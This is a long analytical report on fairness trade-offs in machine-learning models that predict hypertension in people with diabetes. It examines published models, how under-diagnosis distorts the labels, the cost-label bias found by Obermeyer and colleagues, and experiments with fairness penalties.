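There seems to be no usable figure for how the prevalence of hypertension varies with income among people with type 2 diabetes. Columbia Public Health reports that having both conditions is more common among Americans with lower incomes and less education. But this could be because diabetes is more common among them, even if the same share of people with diabetes have hypertension at every income. In the general population, *Prevalence of Self-Reported Hypertension and Antihypertensive Medication Use Among Adults* reports hypertension in 33.8% of people who did not finish high school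 and 25.5% of college graduates in 2021. The table below assumes a similar gap of 8 points between low-income and high-income people with diabetes.

| Groups | Base rates | Gap in points | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and South Asian, UK | 50.6% and 33.3% | 17.3 | Large study, recorded diagnoses |
| White and Black, UK | 50.6% and 46.7% | 3.9 | Large study, but 12.5 if prescriptions count |
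| Over 55 and 30 to 40, Bangladesh | 69.4% and 52.1% | 17.3 | Small study |
| Men and women, Bangladesh | 61.6% and 58.3% | 3.3 | Only 24 women |
| Low and high income, US | unknown | 8 | Assumed |

The missing American figures by ethnicity could be important. In the general population, 58.0% of Black adults had hypertension in 2021 to 2023, compared with 44.5% of all adults, according to *QuickStats* (2024). We can't assume the same gap among people with diabetes. About four in five of them have hypertension by the 130/80 definition, so no group can be much more than 20 points above the average.

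### A model that flags almost everyone

Alqahtani (2025), in *Comparative machine learning models for hypertension prediction in a cohort of patients*, trained ten models on answers from an American health survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. The data covered 35,346 people with diabetes, of whom 26,604 (75%) said they had high blood pressure. The models used age, sex, body mass index, high cholesterol, smoking and physical activity as predictors.

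According to the article, Alqahtani obtained the data in 2023, but people may have answered the survey earlier. The record count and variable names appear to match a popular public extract from the 2015 survey. Neither that extract nor the article distinguishes type 1 from type 2 diabetes. The survey asked about diabetes and hypertension at the same time, so the models estimate who had hypertension when surveyed and cannot show who will develop it.

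The neural network came out best, with an AUC of 0.689, a PPV of 76.3% and a sensitivity of 98.8%. Alqahtani calls the sensitivity excellent and concludes that the model rarely misses hypertension. But the article does not report the false positive rate. Chouldechova's identity recovers it from the other figures. The odds of hypertension in the data are 26,604 to 8,742, or 3.04, so

$$FPR = 3.04 \times \frac{1-0.763}{0.763} \times 0.988 = 0.93$$

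The network therefore flags 93% of people without hypertension. Its accuracy is 76.5%, barely better than the 75.3% a clinic would get by flagging everybody.

The same calculation gives a false positive rate of 41% for the logistic regression, which had a PPV of 83.3% and a sensitivity of 66.6%. Alqahtani tested the models on 10,604 people whom they had not seen in training, and the reported rates imply roughly these counts:

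| | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,334 (97%) | 6,381 (60%) |
| True positives | 7,885 | 5,315 |
| False negatives | 96 | 2,666 |
| False positives | 2,449 | 1,066 |
| True negatives | 174 | 1,557 |

Alqahtani ranks logistic regression last and suggests that it cannot capture complex relationships in the data. Its AUC of 0.682 doesn't support this, because it is almost the same as the neural network's and higher than the random forest's 0.667, which means logistic regression ranks patients about as well as either model. It just applies what amounts to a stricter threshold, so it misses more hypertension and raises fewer false alarms.

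The article reports no results by sex or age, although both were in the data. However, the neural network's overall error rates limit how much its error rates can differ between large groups. It misses only 1.2% of hypertensive people. If two groups each contain half of the hypertensive people, sensitivity would differ most if all the missed cases were in one group. It would then be 97.6% in that group and 100% in the other. By the same reasoning, false positive rates could differ by at most 13 points. Equalised odds therefore nearly holds for two large groups of similar size, such as men and women, because the model classifies almost everyone the same way.

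Small groups do not have this protection. Sensitivity could be as low as 88% in a group containing a tenth of the hypertensive people, and the false positive rate could be as low as 34% in a group containing a tenth of the people without hypertension. Young adults are the most likely example, because age was the strongest predictor and most of the people the network does not flag are probably young.

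If each model had the same error rates in two groups with base rates of 80% and 65%, the predictions would compare as follows.

| | Neural network, 80% / 65% | Logistic regression, 80% / 65% |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 81% / 66% | 87% / 75% |
| Hypertension among the unflagged | 42% / 25% | 69% / 51% |

The neural network's PPV is only about one point above each group's base rate, so its flags add almost no information. The logistic regression's flags are a little more informative, and the gap in PPV between the groups shrinks from 15 points to about 11. But in both groups, more than half of the people it leaves unflagged have hypertension, so a doctor could not safely treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear. For these models, poor prediction is a bigger problem than the conflict between fairness criteria.

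### A model for new cases

A group in Nanjing tried to predict who would develop hypertension after a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. *Development and validation of a machine learning model to predict comorbid hypertension* (2026) used the records of 900 patients without earlier hypertension. The group trained its model on 420 patients from a district hospital and tested it on 180 others from the same hospital and 300 from a community health centre. About 20% of patients in each set developed hypertension (86, 36 and 61 cases).

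The chosen model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used alcohol consumption, triglycerides (a type of blood fat), diabetes duration, type of health insurance, fasting glucose, kidney function and exercise. Its AUC was 0.89 at the hospital and 0.83 at the health centre. It performed much better than the survey models, though the tasks are different.

Several of the reported figures are inconsistent. At the health centre, the model had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. With 61 cases among 300 patients, these rates imply a PPV of about 64% and a negative predictive value of about 92%, but the article gives 81% and 83%. The published values would be correct if 38% of the patients had developed hypertension instead of 20%, and the figures from the hospital's test set also imply a rate of about 38%. A doctor who relied on the published PPV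 would expect about one in five flags to be a false alarm, but the true proportion is closer to one in three.

The published range for the AUC at the health centre, 0.80 to 0.87, also looks too narrow. With so few cases, the standard approximation gives about 0.77 to 0.90. When the researchers divided the health centre's patients into five parts, the average AUC was 0.77.

The timing is unclear too. The model is supposed to predict hypertension within three years of a diabetes diagnosis, from information available at diagnosis. Yet the typical patient had already had diabetes for about eight years, and diabetes duration is one of the predictors. Among those who developed hypertension, the median delay after diagnosis was 3.5 years, so more than half of cases fell outside the three-year window. Patients also needed only one later visit with a blood pressure record to enter the study, and the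 article does not explain whether those with no visits after that one counted as free of hypertension.

Like the survey study, the Nanjing article reports no results by group. It would have been hard to learn much from such results, because the health centre had only 61 cases. If these were split evenly between men and women, the difference in the model's sensitivity between the two groups would be uncertain by about 23 percentage points either way.

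Insurance type is the predictor most obviously relevant to fairness. China has separate schemes for urban employees and other urban residents, and the researchers treat a patient's scheme as a sign of income and access to care. They argue that including it could make predictions more accurate and fairer, and suggest that doctors might monitor patients in the higher-risk scheme more often, which would direct extra care to people who may have had too little. The article does not report hypertension rates for the two schemes, so readers cannot tell how much their base rates differ or whether the model is calibrated in both.

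If 25% of one group and 15% of another developed hypertension, and the model kept its reported sensitivity and specificity in both, PPV would be 70% in the first group and 55% in the second. This 15-point gap in PPV is larger than the ten-point gap in base rates. With the survey models, the gap in PPV was smaller than the gap in base rates, because hypertension was already so common that PPV had little room to rise.

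### How much of the gap reappears in the scores?

The formula in the previous section implies that a calibrated model's average scores must deviate from class balance by at least the base-rate gap multiplied by one minus the lower discrimination slope. Neither article reports a slope, but one can estimate it from the AUC and the base rate if the scores are calibrated and the underlying scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

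For the survey's neural network, this gives a slope of about 0.09. The assumption of normal distributions seems reasonable, because it predicts false positive rates of 94% and 39% at the two sensitivities Alqahtani reports, close to the actual rates of 93% and 41%. For the Nanjing model, the slope is about 0.27, or 0.17 if the true AUC is 0.77. So about nine-tenths of any base-rate gap reappears in the survey model's scores, and about seven-tenths in the Nanjing model's.

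The table gives the smallest difference in average scores each model could achieve and compares it with three tolerances. "Possible" means only that the formula does not rule out the tolerance.

| Base-rate gap | Smallest difference, survey model | Smallest difference, Nanjing model | Tolerance 2 | Tolerance 5 | Tolerance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.8 | 1.5 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
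| 5 points | 4.6 | 3.6 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| 10 points | 9.1 | 7.3 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| 20 points | 18.3 | 14.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The verdicts are the same for the survey model (AUC 0.69) and the Nanjing model (AUC 0.83). Better prediction helps only slightly at these levels. With a tolerance of 5 points, the conflict begins at a base-rate gap of 5.5 points for the survey model and 6.9 for the Nanjing model. As a rough guide, a clinic can compare its base-rate gap directly with its tolerance. If the gap is clearly larger, no model of this quality will satisfy both calibration and class balance.

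In the British figures, the conflict is clear for White and South Asian patients. A calibrated model of existing hypertension would have to give the two groups average scores that differ by about 16 points at the survey model's AUC, and by about 12 at the Nanjing model's. Both differences exceed a tolerance of 10 points. For White and Black patients, the smallest difference is between 3 and 4 points if the label is a recorded diagnosis, which a clinic might accept. If the label is a prescription, the difference is about 11 points for a model as weak as the survey model.

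A gap between age groups like the one in Bangladesh would also rule out a tolerance of 10, but a clinic would probably have little reason to want class balance across age groups. Older people have more hypertension, and a model that uses age to identify them is working as intended. A similar argument applies to part of the ethnic gap. If White and South Asian patients of the same age were hypertensive equally often, the conflict would disappear among patients of the same age, although the two groups' overall average scores would still differ. South Asian patients have lower blood pressure after adjustment for age, which suggests that some conflict would remain.

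The gap in base rates between men and women may be too small to matter, but the evidence for this is poor. With the assumed gap of 8 points between income groups, neither model could meet a tolerance of 5, but both could meet a tolerance of 10.

These limits apply to calibrated scores. The Nanjing article reports good calibration for its patients as a whole, and Alqahtani does not report calibration. A model calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated within groups, so it might have a smaller difference in scores than the table allows.

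### What is the flag for?

The score gaps matter only if somebody acts on the scores. A doctor can check a patient for hypertension with an arm cuff, cheaply and in a few minutes, and this is already routine. In 2021, 96.8% of American adults with diagnosed diabetes had their blood pressure checked within the year, according to CDC. Treatment decisions also depend on the measurement. NCQA's *Blood Pressure Control for Patients With Diabetes (BPD, BPD-E)*, a US healthcare quality measure, gives a treatment goal of under 130/80 mm Hg if the patient can reach it safely, and a risk score cannot show whether the patient has met that goal.

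This leaves little purpose for a model like Alqahtani's, which estimates whether someone has hypertension now from facts such as age and weight. Alqahtani argues that it could make screening cheaper and more efficient. But a clinic using the neural network would send 97% of patients for a blood pressure measurement that nearly all of them get anyway. If it used the logistic regression, it would skip 40% of patients, most of whom have hypertension. Measuring everybody is both fair and medically sensible, and it avoids the conflict because the clinic doesn't need a score to decide whom to measure.

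About 900,000 American adults with diagnosed diabetes, or 3.2%, went without a check. Since about three-quarters of people with diabetes have hypertension, a clinic has good reason to contact every patient who went without one. It could in principle use a model to decide whom to contact first, but reaching these patients is the harder problem.

A more plausible use for a model is helping to choose which patients get home or ambulatory monitoring, since a clinic may not have enough devices for everyone. In ambulatory monitoring, the patient wears an automatic cuff for about a day. It can reveal hypertension that a single clinic reading misses, or show that a high reading was due to nerves.

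The useful question is which patients with a normal reading at the clinic have high blood pressure elsewhere, and neither published model is suited to answering it. Alqahtani's label is whether a person reports having high blood pressure, and the Nanjing label comes from clinic and hospital records. Base rates among patients with normal clinic readings would be lower than those above, and the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller. We therefore don't know whether the conflict binds for this decision.

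The Nanjing researchers suggest using the score to guide closer follow-up. Software could calculate it during routine visits, and doctors could offer high-risk patients more lifestyle advice or more frequent blood pressure checks. These patients do not have hypertension yet, but a current blood pressure reading would probably help to predict who will develop it. Blood pressure is not among the model's seven predictors, so a clinic should check whether the model adds anything to the reading it already has.

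How much the conflict matters here depends on the threshold. The next table shows its effect at three common thresholds if 25% of one group and 15% of another develop hypertension and a calibrated model has an AUC of 0.83 in both. The underlying scores are again assumed to be normally distributed.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, 25% / 15% group | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% / 85% | 55% / 36% | 36% / 29% |
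| 20% | 81% / 67% | 32% / 17% | 46% / 40% |
| 40% | 57% / 39% | 12% / 5% | 62% / 58% |

A low threshold makes sense for offering an extra blood pressure check. At a 10% threshold, the model identifies most future cases in both groups, and sensitivity differs by 8 percentage points. The false positive rates differ by 18 points, but a false positive leads only to an extra check or some advice about exercise. Out of 1,000 patients in each group, the clinic would miss 17 future cases in the first and 23 in the second. With enough staff, it can reduce this difference by lowering the threshold further or following everyone closely.

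If the clinic has to ration follow-up, it must raise the threshold. At 40%, the gap in sensitivity grows to 18 points, so patients in the lower-risk group who will develop hypertension are much less likely to get follow-up than those in the other group. The PPVs are now only 4 points apart, so comparing PPVs alone would make the model look nearly fair. At this higher threshold, the clinic would have to choose between fairness criteria.

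Early treatment could mean treating hypertension soon after it appears. The doctor will then confirm it with a cuff before prescribing anything, which corrects the model's false alarms but not its missed cases if the clinic measures only flagged patients. Early treatment could also mean prescribing drugs to someone with normal blood pressure because of a high score. No measurement on the day can then show whether the prediction was right, and patients who are wrongly flagged will take drugs, and may suffer side effects, for a condition they would not have developed. An unequal false positive rate matters much more here than when a high score leads only to an extra check. The Nanjing article proposes "earlier aggressive interventions" for some patients, but its evidence is far too weak to justify treating people on the basis of the score.

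The conflict therefore binds most clearly when a clinic uses predictions of future hypertension to ration follow-up or start preventive drugs, and the groups' rates of new hypertension differ by more than the clinic will tolerate. Nobody yet knows which groups this applies to, because the British ethnic gaps are in existing hypertension rather than new cases.

### Which figures are missing?

The first missing figure is the rate at which people in each group who have type 2 diabetes but not hypertension develop hypertension over a fixed period. National health records could supply this. In *Predicting the risk of diabetes complications using machine learning*, Nghiem, Wilson and colleagues (2023) linked census, hospital and welfare records for about 146,000 New Zealanders with diabetes and tested their models separately for ethnic groups. They predicted heart disease and stroke, not hypertension,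 and compared the groups by AUC, which doesn't measure calibration or error rates. But a similar dataset with blood pressure records would be large enough to measure the rate of new hypertension, calibration and error rates in each group.

For a model of existing hypertension, much of the work needs no new patients. The survey that Alqahtani used records sex, age, ethnicity and education. Alqahtani's test set of 10,604 people would be enough to compare the logistic regression's false positive rates for men and women to within about 4 percentage points. Estimates for smaller groups would be less certain, and the results would still be based on self-reported rather than measured blood pressure.

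The Nanjing model would need a much larger test than its external one, which had 300 patients in total. Measuring a difference in sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, when sensitivity is about 70%, requires roughly 650 new cases in each group, or about 3,200 patients per group at an incidence of 20%. For each group, the researchers should report calibration, the discrimination slope, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at the threshold doctors would use. They should report the same figures for a simple rule based on the last blood pressure reading, because a clinic has no reason to accept the model's trade-offs if the rule predicts as well.

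## What if diagnoses are recorded unequally across groups?

The 17-point gap between White and South Asian patients in Britain is a gap in recorded diagnoses. The same gap could appear if both groups had hypertension equally often but doctors diagnosed it less often in one. The theorems apply to any recorded outcome, so a base-rate gap that exists only in the records creates the same conflict between fairness criteria as a real one.

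### Two identical groups with different records

Suppose that the clinic's two groups are in fact equally ill, with 700 hypertensive people out of 1,000 in each. Doctors have diagnosed all of them in group A but only five in seven in group B, so group B's recorded base rate is 50%. Suppose also that the model's flags work equally well in both groups, with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true false positive rate of 30%, and that it flags undiagnosed people as often as diagnosed ones. Group B then looks like this:

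| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed hypertension | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Undiagnosed hypertension | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No hypertension | 90 | 210 | 300 |

Testing the model against the records merges the last two rows and counts 250 false positives instead of 90. The apparent false positive rate is then 50% in group B and 30% in group A, and the apparent PPV is 62% in group B and 86% in group A. The model appears to raise too many false alarms in group B, although 160 of those 250 flags are correct.

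If a developer uses the records to turn the flags into calibrated scores, flagged patients get 0.86 in group A and 0.62 in group B, and unflagged patients get 0.40 and 0.29. The true risks are the same in both groups, so every score in group B is too low. But the scores pass a calibration test, because 62% of the flagged patients in group B have a recorded diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.7, the clinic would act on 650 people in group A and nobody in group B. If it also used the scores to decide whose blood pressure to measure, it would find few new cases in group B, and the records would seem to confirm the low scores.

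Equalising error rates on the same records doesn't fix this. Hardt and colleagues' method looks for a pair of error rates that both groups can reach, and the best useful pair for group B is a recorded sensitivity of 80% and a recorded false positive rate of 50%. The method would therefore leave group B's flags unchanged and make group A's less accurate by adding and removing some at random. The recorded error rates would then be equal, but the true false positive rate would be 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The clinic could instead cancel two in five of group B's flags to bring the recorded false positive rate down to 30%, but it would then find only 336 of the group's 700 hypertensive people instead of 560.

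*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that when the rate of label errors differs between groups, a model can satisfy equalised odds on the faulty labels but violate it on the true ones. In a simulation, *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) mislabelled 40% of the majority group and varied the share mislabelled in the minority group from 0% to 45%. As the gap between the two shares grew, a model trained to satisfy equalised odds agreed less with the best possible model in the minority group.

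If the records were complete, scores of 0.86 and 0.40 in both groups would satisfy every fairness criterion, because the groups are identical. The criteria conflict only because some diagnoses are missing from the records.

### Which rates are wrong, and in which direction?

The example assumed that undiagnosed patients resemble diagnosed ones, which may be too optimistic. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer test results on file, so a model may give them lower scores. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how far the true rates can be from the recorded ones when nobody knows who the missed cases are. For their main results, they assume that some cases go unrecorded but every recorded case is real. At the clinic, the model might have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 200 undiagnosed people in group B.

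| Group B | From the records | True rate in the example | Possible range | Error in the recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 70% | 70% | Too low |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 57% to 86% | Too high if the model flags fewer than 80% of missed cases |
| False positive rate | 50% | 30% | 17% to 83% | Too high if it flags more than half of missed cases |
| PPV | 62% | 86% | 62% to 92% | Never too high |
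| Negative predictive value | 71% | 60% | 14% to 71% | Never too low |
| Flagging rate | 65% | 65% | 65% | None |

Recorded sensitivity probably overstates true sensitivity. It would understate it only if the model flagged undiagnosed cases more often than diagnosed ones, and Fogliato and colleagues think the equivalent is unlikely for criminal defendants. Equal flagging rates are the only criterion a clinic can check without trusting the diagnoses.

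Under-diagnosis also makes a real gap in base rates look smaller when doctors miss the same share of cases in both groups. If the true base rates were 70% and 50% and doctors missed two in seven cases in each group, the records would show 50% and 36%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

### How much hypertension goes unrecorded?

In the United States, only 59.2% of adults with hypertension knew they had it in 2021 to 2023, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2024). The survey measured people's blood pressure and asked whether a health professional had ever told them it was high. Hypertension was more common in men than in women (50.8% versus 44.6%), but men who had it were less likely to know (55.2% versus 63.6%). Multiplying these figures, about 28% of each sex had hypertension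 and knew it. A model trained on what people report would therefore show no gap between men and women, although the real gap is 6 percentage points.

Unequal diagnosis can also exaggerate a real gap between groups. *The impact of using self-report versus objective measures of cardiometabolic conditions* (Nichols, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared reported diagnoses with measurements in 55,392 adults in India, nearly all aged 45 or over. Women had more hypertension than men and were also more likely to have a diagnosis, so the gap in self-reports was twice the real one. Self-reports missed many cases but gave roughly the right gaps between urban and rural residents and between people with different levels of education.

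| Comparison | Gap when measured | Gap in known or reported diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| US, men minus women | 6 points | 0 points |
| US, aged 60 and over minus 18 to 39 | 48 points | 46 points |
| India, women minus men | 5 points | 10 points |
| India, urban minus rural | 14 points | 12 points |
| India, graduate education minus no school | 10 points | 10 points |

These surveys cover the general population. People with diabetes see doctors more often, so their records may be more complete. In an Australian town, Burvill, Murray and colleagues (2022) found that among people with hypertension, those with diabetes had 1.6 times the odds of reporting it compared with those without (*Comparing self-reported and measured hypertension and hypercholesterolaemia*). But their records can still omit many cases. *Hypertension and undiagnosed hypertension among Bangladeshi adults* reports that 25.2%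 of people with diabetes had diagnosed hypertension and another 20.5% had it without a diagnosis, so doctors had missed almost half of the cases.

Access to care also affects who gets diagnosed. Among 24,915 American primary care patients with hypertension, 28.6% had no diagnosis, according to *Risk factors of undiagnosed and uncontrolled hypertension in primary care patients*. The odds of being undiagnosed were 43% higher for patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, and 32% higher for those who paid for their own care.

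Irregular visits cause a particular problem for models that predict new cases. Suppose 20% of each of two groups develop hypertension, and doctors have a 50% chance of diagnosing it at each later visit. If patients in the first group make three later visits and patients in the second make one, the records will show new hypertension in 17.5% of the first group and 10% of the second. The Nanjing study required only one later visit with a blood pressure record, so its model may partly predict who comes back to the doctor.

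### Errors in the reading and changes in the definition

Measuring everyone's blood pressure at the clinic would help, but the label would still be imperfect. Hundemer, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Misclassification of Hypertension Status*, compared clinic readings with 24-hour ambulatory readings in 964 patients at a specialist clinic in Ottawa. The clinic reading was normal in 54% of the 668 patients with high ambulatory readings, and high in 49% of the 296 with normal ambulatory readings. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary practice, because doctors had referred the patients and 83% were already taking blood pressure drugs. In a Swiss population sample, *Epidemiology of Masked and White-Coat Hypertension* found that 15.8% of people had high blood pressure only outside the clinic and 2.6% only inside it.

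These errors may differ between the sexes. According to *Sex differences in hypertension. Do we need a sex-specific guideline?*, hypertension that appears only at the clinic is more common in women, while hypertension that appears only outside the clinic typically affects older men. Clinic readings would then overstate women's base rate relative to men's. The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. In Gupta (2026), *A comparative analysis of blood pressure categorization*, 42% of White women and 21% of Black women had high readings only at the clinic, but the study included just 55 women, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

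Using the wrong cuff size can also create a gap in recorded diagnoses. A cuff one size too small raises the systolic (upper) reading by 4.8 mm Hg on average, and one a size too large lowers it by 3.6 mm Hg, according to a trial cited in *Attention to blood pressure cuff sizes is important*. A clinic that used a medium cuff on everyone would overstate hypertension in whichever group had more people with large arms.

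Even with perfect readings, the base rate depends on the definition. Burvill and colleagues counted people as hypertensive if they took blood pressure drugs or had a reading above a cut-off. The base rate was 43.1% with a cut-off of 140/90 and 26.3% with 160/100. Self-reports identified 58.5% of cases under the first definition and 81.7% under the second. A reported diagnosis is therefore a better label for severe or treated hypertension than for hypertension as guidelines define it. Alqahtani defines hypertension as blood pressure above 140/90 but uses reported diagnoses as the label, so the models predict something narrower than that definition.

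American guidelines lowered the cut-off for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017. About half of adults met the new definition, but the share who reported a diagnosis stayed at 30% from 2017 to 2021. *Prevalence of Self-Reported Hypertension and Antihypertensive Medication Use Among Adults* suggests that this was partly because practice changes slowly and some guidelines and quality measures kept the old cut-off. If group A's doctors used the lower cut-off and group B's used the higher, the American figures for adults with diabetes suggest that the groups' recorded base rates would differ by about 10 percentage points, even if both groups had the same distribution of blood pressure.

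### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known label failure in health care involved a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider those in the top 45%.

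The algorithm did not use race, and its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It was well calibrated for that label. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes and hypertension.

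The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) and more emergency visits.

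To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, so a new model would probably raise the share by less. The researchers then trained three models, again without race, that differed only in the label.

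| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model that predicted illness was less accurate at predicting cost, which matters only if the programme is meant to save money.

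Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

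The new label counts chronic conditions, which also come from medical records. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, this count would still understate their needs.

### Should anyone take a recorded gap as given?

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that labels often contain errors that reflect structural inequality, so a developer who accepts recorded outcomes may build unequal care into the model. Fogliato and colleagues make a similar argument about crime, and show that even a small bias in the records can undermine a conclusion about fairness. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

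But the true rates can also differ between groups. The higher hypertension rate given earlier for Black Americans comes from a CDC survey that measured blood pressure, so missed diagnoses cannot explain it. Diagnosis rates are also similar. Ibrahim, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in unawareness of cardiovascular disease risk factors*, found that 13.7% of Black and 15.8% of White adults with hypertension did not know they had it, using the 140/90 definition. Worse living conditions or worse medical care in the past may have caused part of the difference, but the patients still have hypertension. A model that assumed equal rates would underestimate Black patients' risk, and they could miss out on treatment as a result.

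Assuming equal reoffending rates does not make the disparities disappear either. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS on the assumption that White defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, but that the police arrested fewer of the White defendants who reoffended. Under most assumptions about who escaped arrest, the disparities grew. Their formulas, which correct for missed arrests, put the false positive rate for White defendants between 5% and 29%, well below the 45% for Black defendants. If two groups reoffend equally often, a tool with equal error rates must rate the same share of each as high-risk, but COMPAS gave that rating to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants.

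A clinic can measure blood pressure directly, which is not true of crime. Developers can therefore measure how much of a gap in recorded diagnoses between groups is real, instead of having to assume an answer.

### Checking and replacing the label

The most direct check is to measure a random sample of people who have no diagnosis, preferably with home or ambulatory monitors. In the example, 40% of the 500 undiagnosed people in group B are hypertensive. Measuring 100 of them would give an estimate of the group's true base rate to within about 5 points. If the clinic sampled flagged and unflagged people separately, it would find hypertension in about 64% of the flagged and 16% of the unflagged, and could use these rates to correct sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV. It needs to do the same in group A, whose records may also be incomplete. A developer can also use such a sample in training.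 *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proposes using a small set of patients with known true labels to correct for label errors that vary from patient to patient.

If the clinic cannot measure anyone, it can recalculate its results for different amounts of under-diagnosis, as Fogliato and colleagues do, and report how many missed cases would overturn its conclusion. In the example the ranges are wide, so the clinic cannot tell from the records alone whether the model treats group B fairly. Automated tools are not a safe substitute. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested one meant to tell whether a disparity comes from the model's inputs or from its labels. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly on synthetic data, but when the researchers gave it the wrong list of suspect inputs, it recognised none of the 48 cases that came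 from the model and gave no warning of the failure.

A better label for hypertension would combine blood pressure readings with current treatment, using the same cut-off and the same number of readings for every group. It needs to include treatment because successful drugs bring readings down to normal. Treatment alone would be a poor label because, among Americans who report hypertension, 68.5% of women take drugs for it, compared with 59.4% of men.

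A perfect label removes only the part of the conflict that comes from errors in the records. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B actually have hypertension, the theorems still apply to the corrected data. Correcting the labels can also reveal a conflict that did not appear in the records. American men and women report having hypertension at almost the same rate, so a model trained on their reports could satisfy both calibration and class balance. If the label is measured blood pressure instead, the base rates differ by 6 points, and a calibrated model with a discrimination slope of 0.3 would have to violate class balance by at least 4 points.

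## What trade-offs have been measured in clinical risk models?

Researchers have trained clinical models with and without fairness requirements and compared the results for each group of patients. The most detailed experiments come from Stanford University and date from 2020 to 2022. Audits from 2025 and 2026 give fewer figures, and few report both calibration and error rates for the same groups.

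### Penalising differences between groups

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. They used records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, insurance claims for about 8.1 million hospital patients, and records of 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. They divided patients by age, sex and, where the data allowed, ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping.

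Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Pfohl and colleagues looked instead for the model that minimised

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{difference between the groups' scores}$$

and raised the weight $\lambda$ in ten steps from 0.001 to 10. For equalised odds, the second term compares the groups' scores among patients who had the outcome, and separately among those who did not. If it fell to zero, the groups would have equal error rates at every threshold, which the theorems rule out for a calibrated, imperfect model when base rates differ.

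Without a penalty, the models were close to calibrated in each group but did not rank patients equally well. These are the figures for readmission to Stanford's hospitals:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 5.4% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Average overestimate of risk, in points | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

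The overestimates are small in absolute terms, but 0.7 points is about an eighth of Black patients' readmission rate. The low AUC for Black patients looks more serious but is uncertain, because the test set was a random tenth of the patients and held only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted. The standard approximation gives an uncertainty of about ±0.09 in that AUC.

As the penalty for unequal error rates grew, AUC and the other performance measures fell steadily in every group, with few exceptions. Calibration within groups generally got worse too. Penalties for unequal flagging rates had more varied effects. One raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, though a change that small could be due to chance. The penalties did not always reduce the differences they were meant to reduce. When Pfohl and colleagues tried to equalise the scores of readmitted men and women, the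 strongest penalty left a slightly larger difference in the test data than no penalty at all.

They acknowledge that their method may exaggerate the trade-offs, because training methods that impose fairness as a fixed constraint might achieve it with smaller ones.

### What a treatment threshold comes to mean

Loss of calibration matters most when doctors act at a fixed level of risk. American guidelines recommend that doctors consider cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and high-intensity statins for those above 20%. These thresholds come from trials and mark the risk at which the expected benefit of treatment outweighs the side effects. They make sense only if people who score 7.5% have an actual risk of 7.5%.

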